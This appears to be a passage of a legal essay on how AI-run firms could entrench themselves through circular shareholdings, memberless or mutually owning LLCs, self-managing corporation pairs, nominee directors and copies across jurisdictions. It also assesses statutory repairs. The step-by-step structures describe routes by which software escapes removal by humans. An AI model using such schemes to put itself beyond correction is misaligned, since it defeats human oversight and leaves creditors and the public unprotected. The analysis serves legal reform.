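Existing voting limits would let outside shareholders remove the management of AI-run firms in a loop only if all of these conditions held:

- The companies have issued shares of a kind that the limits cover.
- At least one holding is large enough to cross a threshold.
- Outside holders remain who can use the votes that are left.
- Someone with the right to sue does so.
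- The law that governs the issuer contains a voting limit.

Founders can avoid the limits by choosing a permissive law, such as Bermuda's, before anyone else invests. They can also stay below the thresholds by spreading the shares across more companies. For example, if six companies each own 20% of each of the other five, they have no outside shareholders and can still vote all their shares under Japan's one-quarter rule.

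Until now, the main difficulties with such a group have been paying for it and keeping its managers allied. AI could ease both problems. LoPucki reported in 2018 that registering a company could cost as little as $70, and software can run an extra company without another management team. He also argued that identical copies of an algorithm might cooperate "without the necessity for agreement or collusion", because each could predict the others by examining its own code. Human managers are more likely to quarrel or to accept a bidder's offer.

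But copies cooperate reliably only if they have the same goals. If one copy's task is to increase A's profits and another's is to increase B's, a bidder could divide them by offering B a high price for its shares in A. Identical systems also share weaknesses. A supplier that can update or shut down the software could replace the management of every company in the loop at once, which outside shareholders could not do. The firms would then depend on the supplier and would not be algorithmic entities in LoPucki's sense.

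A founder who forms all the companies herself doesn't have to pay to buy out shareholders. There are also no outside investors whose money the managers have used to keep themselves in office. The people at risk are creditors, customers and the public, and the voting limits do little to protect them.

In Delaware, those people usually cannot start the court case either, and the board in a fully closed loop stays in office even if nobody can vote.

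### One AI system in several companies

Suppose four Delaware corporations each own 20% of each of the other three, and the same AI system decides how all four vote. In each company, the other three together have 60% of the votes. A challenger would argue that the four are under common control.

Section 160(c) applies only if the issuer controls the holder. A has only 20% of the votes in B, and using the same software as B does not give A any more. The words "otherwise controls" would not help either. Even if they covered B, the system would control both companies, and A would still not control B. *Speiser* would be of little use, because A paid for much less of B than the 95% interest in that case.

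Under section 18(2) of the German Stock Corporation Act, companies under unified management form a group even if none of them controls another. But the limits on holding and voting a parent's shares depend on control or majority ownership, so unified management alone does not suspend any voting rights.

A Japanese court would have more room to act, because it can count the votes of A's close allies when it decides whether B is A's subsidiary. The best evidence would be who can change the system's instructions. If A's officers can edit the instructions that determine how B, C and D vote, A has real power over them. If each company sets its own instructions, the shared software is weak evidence of such power. If nobody can change the instructions, the companies may vote together without any of them controlling the others.

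Rules on concerted action look more promising because they do not require one company to control another, but they usually require an agreement or understanding. Copies of an AI system that vote alike without communicating may have neither. A challenger could instead look for an understanding among the human managers who handed their companies' votes to the same system. If each did so knowing that the others would too, a court might treat their decisions as an agreement. The case would be weak if thousands of unrelated firms had bought the same product.

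American law requires disclosure from anyone who controls more than 5% of a public company's shares, alone or in a group. In LoPucki's example, an algorithmic entity owns 51% of a private equity firm, which owns 40 million shares of a public company. He calculates that the entity would have to report 51% of those shares, or 20.4 million. But the regulation he quotes covers anyone with the power to direct a vote, so the entity should probably report all 40 million. The algorithm itself would not have to report, because it is not a person. LoPucki expects a controlling owner that named no humans behind it to attract an investigation.

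### Companies with no members

The limited liability company, or LLC, is harder to fit into the voting rules. This American form of business protects its owners, called members, from its debts and leaves most of its internal organization to a contract called the operating agreement.

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that software can run an LLC that has no members at all. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the steps:

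1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement that commits it to act as a software system determines.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC any equipment and intellectual property that the system needs.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the LLC without members.

The software does not have to be intelligent, but a court must be able to verify its decisions. The LLC can then own property, make contracts and sue, so the software gets most of the practical benefits of legal personhood even though it is not a legal person.

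The founder's withdrawal is the controversial step. Under a uniform act that more than twenty states have used as a model, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern argues in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that this is only a default rule, which the operating agreement can change or remove. New York allows 180 days "or such other period" as the agreement provides.

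The July 2021 text of the Wyoming Secretary of State's *Wyoming Limited Liability Company Act* supports his reading for that state. Section 17-29-701 contains the 90-day rule. Section 17-29-110, which lists what an operating agreement may not change, includes a court's power to dissolve the company but not the 90-day rule.

The same act makes it harder for a founder to cut all ties with the LLC. A member who withdraws keeps any right to distributions (payments from the company to its owners) unless she transfers it. A former member can also ask a court to dissolve the LLC if those running it act illegally or fraudulently, or oppress her in a way that harms her directly. The operating agreement cannot remove the court's power to do this. But the provision refers to "managers or those members in control", and an LLC run only by software may have neither.

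### Scherer's objections and Bayern's replies

The lawyer Matthew Scherer rejects Bayern's reading of the statutes, mainly in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). Bayern says the paper relies largely on definitions. New York defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons", so in Scherer's view a company that loses its last member stops being an LLC. He also argues that the uniform act requires either members or managers to run the company, and that courts would reject a result as absurd as a company with no people in it.

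Bayern replies that definitions do not override a statute's working provisions. New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and another section of the same statute allows an LLC to continue for a time without members. Virginia lets people form an LLC before it has any members and sets no default time limit. The uniform act defines a member-managed LLC as one that is not manager-managed, so the label does not prove that any members exist. Bayern adds that a dissolved LLC continues to exist while someone settles its affairs, which can take years.

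Bayern has the better argument about definitions, but his examples don't settle the question. Legislatures allowed LLCs without members mainly so that lawyers could form companies in advance and add owners later, or so that a business could survive an owner's death. A court could accept these temporary gaps and still refuse to let an operating agreement make one permanent.

Bayern is more persuasive on how a case might reach court. He imagines a robot-run LLC that buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbors discover that a robot runs the LLC. It is unclear what legal wrong they have suffered. Bayern asks whether the former owner, if she sued, should get the house back and also keep the money. By then the LLC might have made thousands of other contracts, and a court would be reluctant to undo them all.

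### Two LLCs that own each other

A founder can avoid the argument about members by using two LLCs. She forms A and B, gives each an operating agreement that hands its decisions to software, makes each a member of the other, and then withdraws from both. Each LLC now has one member, so the 90-day rule does not apply. LoPucki doubts that the statutes allow LLCs without members, but he accepts that this pair would work. According to Bayern, Scherer also seems to accept that it would work in practice.

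This is a fully closed loop, and section 160(c) does not reach it because that section covers only votes on a corporation's stock. Bayern says the typical LLC statute has no equivalent because these statutes were generally not concerned with takeovers of public companies. In Wyoming, the operating agreement governs members' voting rights, and the list of things it may not change does not mention votes held through a subsidiary. For LLCs formed since July 2010, a majority of the members normally means a majority by head count, so a threshold based on a fraction of the shares could not be applied.

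Adding a copy of section 160(c) to every LLC statute would not solve the problem. Neither LLC needs to vote, because the operating agreements already put the software in charge. If the law suspended the votes, nobody could amend those agreements, and the software would be even harder to remove.

Bayern also shows that an LLC can have many members who are all powerless. He imagines 1,000 scattered strangers who each accept a small payment to become members. Any new business decision or change to the operating agreement needs the consent of 990 of them, and the founder pays 20 (11 would be enough) to promise always to vote no. All 1,000 already have the right to vote, and the 99% requirement protects the software, so a rule that restores votes to outside holders would change nothing.

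An operating agreement could let human members keep the power to overrule the software, and many founders would want that. A sole member can normally rewrite the agreement and take the profits. Bayern's techniques matter only when a founder wants to give up that power permanently.

### LoPucki's pair of corporations

LoPucki thinks that corporations can form a similar pair. Section 141 of Delaware's statute requires directors to be natural persons, but it lets a certificate of incorporation provide for management without a board. To test this, he formed BA 230 Corporation, whose certificate provided for management by an LLC and no board. Delaware's Secretary of State accepted the filing, but this is limited evidence because acceptance does not settle whether every clause in the document is valid.

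In his design, two such corporations manage each other and one algorithm runs both. The subsidiary issues all of its shares to the parent, and the parent issues none. The parent therefore has no shareholders to object and no votes that section 160(c) could suspend. *Best Lock* confirms that a parent may vote its subsidiary's shares, and this parent would control its subsidiary through the management arrangement even without those votes.

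The design has some weaknesses. The parent cannot do anything that needs its shareholders' approval, such as merging with another company. A few courts have also held that the people who set up a company may own it even if it never issued shares. LoPucki would solve this by having another company act as founder, give up any claim to the shares and then dissolve.

A variation in which the parent issued shares and the subsidiary held them all would test section 160(c) more directly. The control test depends on whether the parent holds a majority of the subsidiary's shares "entitled to vote" for directors. But the subsidiary has no board to elect, so on a literal reading it has no such shares and the test cannot apply. A court could rely on *Speiser* and hold that the shares belong to the parent. That would suspend the only votes in the parent and leave the algorithm in charge.

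LoPucki considers these entities dangerous because nobody can deter them. A human manager risks prison and pressure from friends or colleagues, while an algorithm risks only the money it spends. It can also copy itself into companies in other jurisdictions. In his example, ten jurisdictions each have a 90% chance of banning algorithmic entities. If an entity had a copy in each, one copy would survive on average. If the ten decisions were independent, the chance that at least one copy survived would be about 65%.

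Bayern sees less danger, since software can already act through any person or company willing to cooperate. LoPucki answers that the law can punish the person who cooperates. His point is strong for crime but weaker for an ordinary business, because contracts, lawsuits and the loss of assets can still limit what the company does.

### Countries that require a human

Other countries are stricter than the American states about who must own and manage a company. LoPucki examined eight jurisdictions and chose the common type of company in each that was most open to control by an algorithm. All eight required at least one member or shareholder, which rules out Bayern's company with no members, but all allowed that member or shareholder to be another company.

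| Company | Did the law prohibit circular ownership? | Human required in management |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cayman Islands LLC | No | None |
| Ras Al Khaimah offshore company (United Arab Emirates) | Weakly | None |
| British company | Yes | One director |
| Chinese LLC | No | One director and one supervisor |
| German GmbH | No | One director |
| Japanese LLC | No | One representative |
| Indian limited liability partnership | No | Two designated partners |
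| Swiss LLC | Yes | One managing director |

These are LoPucki's findings from 2018, and China has since revised its company law. His German result fits Fest's example of two GmbHs that each own 65% of the other. Bayern and five co-authors reached a similar conclusion about Switzerland in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (2017). In a passage LoPucki quotes, they wrote that a Swiss stock corporation cannot give software the practical equivalent of legal personhood without human involvement, because the corporation needs at least one human director.

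A required human director may have little real power. LoPucki describes a market for nominee directors, who lend their names to a company and follow someone else's instructions. Two of them had each held more than 4,000 directorships. Nominees' contracts typically require them to resign on request, and some give the real controller a power of attorney. In Britain, two corporate directors could outvote the one human director.

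The requirement is still useful, because it gives courts and regulators a person to question and perhaps hold liable. Bayern suggests in *Business Law Beyond Business* that public records should more directly track nominees, and that lawmakers should reconsider how far nominees are responsible for what their companies do. A nominee who risked personal liability would have a reason to find out what the software was doing.

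Relying on nominees would be harder for a public company. Investors expect well-known directors, and a company without a board might be unable to sell its shares. But LoPucki thinks an algorithmic entity with a controlling stake could recruit respectable directors, as human controlling shareholders do. He points to Facebook, where Mark Zuckerberg had 55.9% of the votes and could remove any director.

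### Creditors and regulators

Creditors can sometimes break a loop of corporations. If B fails to pay a debt, a creditor who wins in court can generally have B's shares in A sold. The buyer becomes an outside holder, so the shares can be voted again.

Wyoming's law makes this harder for LLCs. A member's creditor can get only a charging order, which redirects the member's distributions to the creditor. The creditor cannot take the membership interest, even if the debtor is the only member. A loop of two Wyoming LLCs would therefore stay closed, and the creditor might receive nothing if the software never paid distributions.

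Bankruptcy is more of a threat. If members manage the LLC, a member that goes bankrupt normally loses its membership. B's bankruptcy would then leave A with no members and start the 90-day period, unless A's operating agreement provided otherwise. An LLC's own creditors can also claim its assets directly. Lenders that understand these structures may refuse to lend without a human guarantor.

Regulators can act without a vote. The Wyoming Secretary of State can begin proceedings to take away an LLC's legal status if it ignores a valid subpoena or if nobody can serve legal papers on it. The general act also bars a Wyoming LLC from acting as a bank or insurer. These powers can stop a badly run company, but officials have no reason to use them against an AI-run firm that answers its mail and pays its fees.

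### Laws that deny AI legal personhood

Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 enacted laws that deny legal personhood to AI, along with animals and parts of the natural environment. These laws prevent a court from treating an AI system as a person who can own shares. They do little to restrict the structures that Bayern and LoPucki describe, in which the company is the legal person and owns the shares. A court might read such a law as a general policy against giving software the powers of a legal person indirectly, but the wording does not require that reading.

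A ban on AI systems holding office would address the problem more directly. House Bill 469, introduced in Ohio in 2025, would bar them from serving as a company's director, officer or manager, though whether it has passed needs checking. Even under such a ban, a human nominee could hold the office and follow the system's instructions. In LoPucki's design the named manager is another company, so a court would have to look behind that company to find the software.

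### Possible repairs

A legislature could suspend a holder's votes whenever the same person or system runs the issuer and decides how the holder votes. This would cover the four companies with 20% stakes and a ring of companies under the same managers. It would also affect a family business in which one person runs two companies with small stakes in each other.

The hardest part of this rule would be defining "the same system". If it meant any copy of a commercial product, two unrelated companies could lose their votes because they had bought the same software. If it meant a single installation, a group could avoid the rule by running separate copies. A better test would be whether the same person can change the instructions in both companies, or whether both received the same unchangeable instructions from one founder. Inspectors of election could not apply this test from a share register,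 so a court would need the companies' technical records.

The law could also add up all the holdings in a network. For example, it could count every stake of at least 5% in an ownership loop and suspend the votes on those stakes once they passed a quarter of the issuer's total. In the group of four, this would suspend 60% of the votes in each company, and challengers would need just over half of the remaining 40%. In a ring of three 30% stakes, challengers would need just over half of the outside votes instead of more than 71.4%. The rule would not cover Iwai's group of fifty-two companies with 1% stakes. Lowering the minimum to 1% would cover them but also many ordinary investments, especially in an economy with investors as widely connected as Allianz was in Germany. Limiting the rule to elections of directors would reduce the burden on those investments.

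The law would have to add up votes and not ultimate economic ownership. If companies in a group own a fraction *s* of each member, outside holders directly receive 1 − *s* of every dollar of a member's value. The rest belongs to other members, whose outside holders receive the same fraction of that, and so on. Their total is

(1 − *s*)(1 + *s* + *s*² + …) = 1

whenever *s* is less than one. In the group of four, the outside holders ultimately own everything but have only 40% of the votes. A register of ultimate owners would show nothing unusual until the group bought the last outside share.

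A third possibility is to require directors to win a majority of the votes cast by outside holders. This would work for stakes of any size and would not require a court to decide which firm controls the other. Delaware already uses approval by disinterested stockholders to protect some transactions from claims of disloyalty. The law would also have to specify what happens when no candidate wins, because sitting directors would gain from a failed election if they stayed on by default.

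A fully closed loop has no outside votes to count, so this rule would need a minimum level of outside ownership. The law could require every chain of ownership to lead eventually to someone outside the group. It should not apply the minimum to each company separately, because ordinary groups contain many wholly owned subsidiaries. Those subsidiaries would pass the ownership-chain test because their parents have outside shareholders. A closed loop would fail, and a court could order its companies to sell shares or dissolve.

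| Rule | Main gap | Ordinary groups affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suspend votes under common decision-making | Separate copies that vote alike | Family companies and firms with shared managers |
| Add up holdings across a network | Many very small stakes | Large investors and their business partners |
| Require a majority of outside votes | Fully closed loops, unless there is a minimum | Companies with few or passive outside holders |
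| Require every chain to end outside the group | Outside owners with no real power | Nonprofits and businesses that foundations own |

Nonprofits seriously complicate the last rule. LoPucki notes that a nonprofit corporation may have no members and a board that chooses its own successors. So the law already accepts some organizations whose managers no owner can remove. A legislature would have to exempt nonprofits or explain why a business loop is different. One good reason to treat them differently is that charities usually answer to a public official for how they use their money, while a business loop need not.

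LoPucki's proposals go beyond company voting. He would regulate the programming of advanced AI, ban algorithms from controlling companies, require every company to reveal the people who ultimately own or control it, and have governments trace international payments in real time. A ban on control by algorithms would cover LLCs as well as corporations. But Bayern points out that no clear line separates a company run by software from one whose human managers follow detailed procedures. A legislature could draw the line at whether a named person can overrule the software, though a nominee might have that power and never use it.

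LoPucki doubts that any of these changes could succeed, because states and countries compete to sell company registrations and founders can register wherever the rules are weakest. Legislatures have been more willing to act than he expected. He reported an estimate that an earlier American bill on disclosing company owners had a 1% chance of passing, but Congress enacted such a law in 2021. The same year, Delaware extended section 160(c) to shares held by partnerships and LLCs. But his doubts have some support, since the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from the disclosure law in March 2025.

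Voting is governed by the law of the place where the company that issued the shares was formed, so a state that changed its rule would not bind companies formed elsewhere. A country could instead attach the rule to something the company needs locally, such as a stock exchange listing or a license, as Panama did when it tied its voting ban to registration with its securities commission. In the United States, a state that tried this with a foreign company might face the constitutional objections that the Delaware Supreme Court raised in *McDermott*. A condition in federal securities law would avoid the objection to fifty different state rules, but it would not cover private companies that never sell shares to the public.
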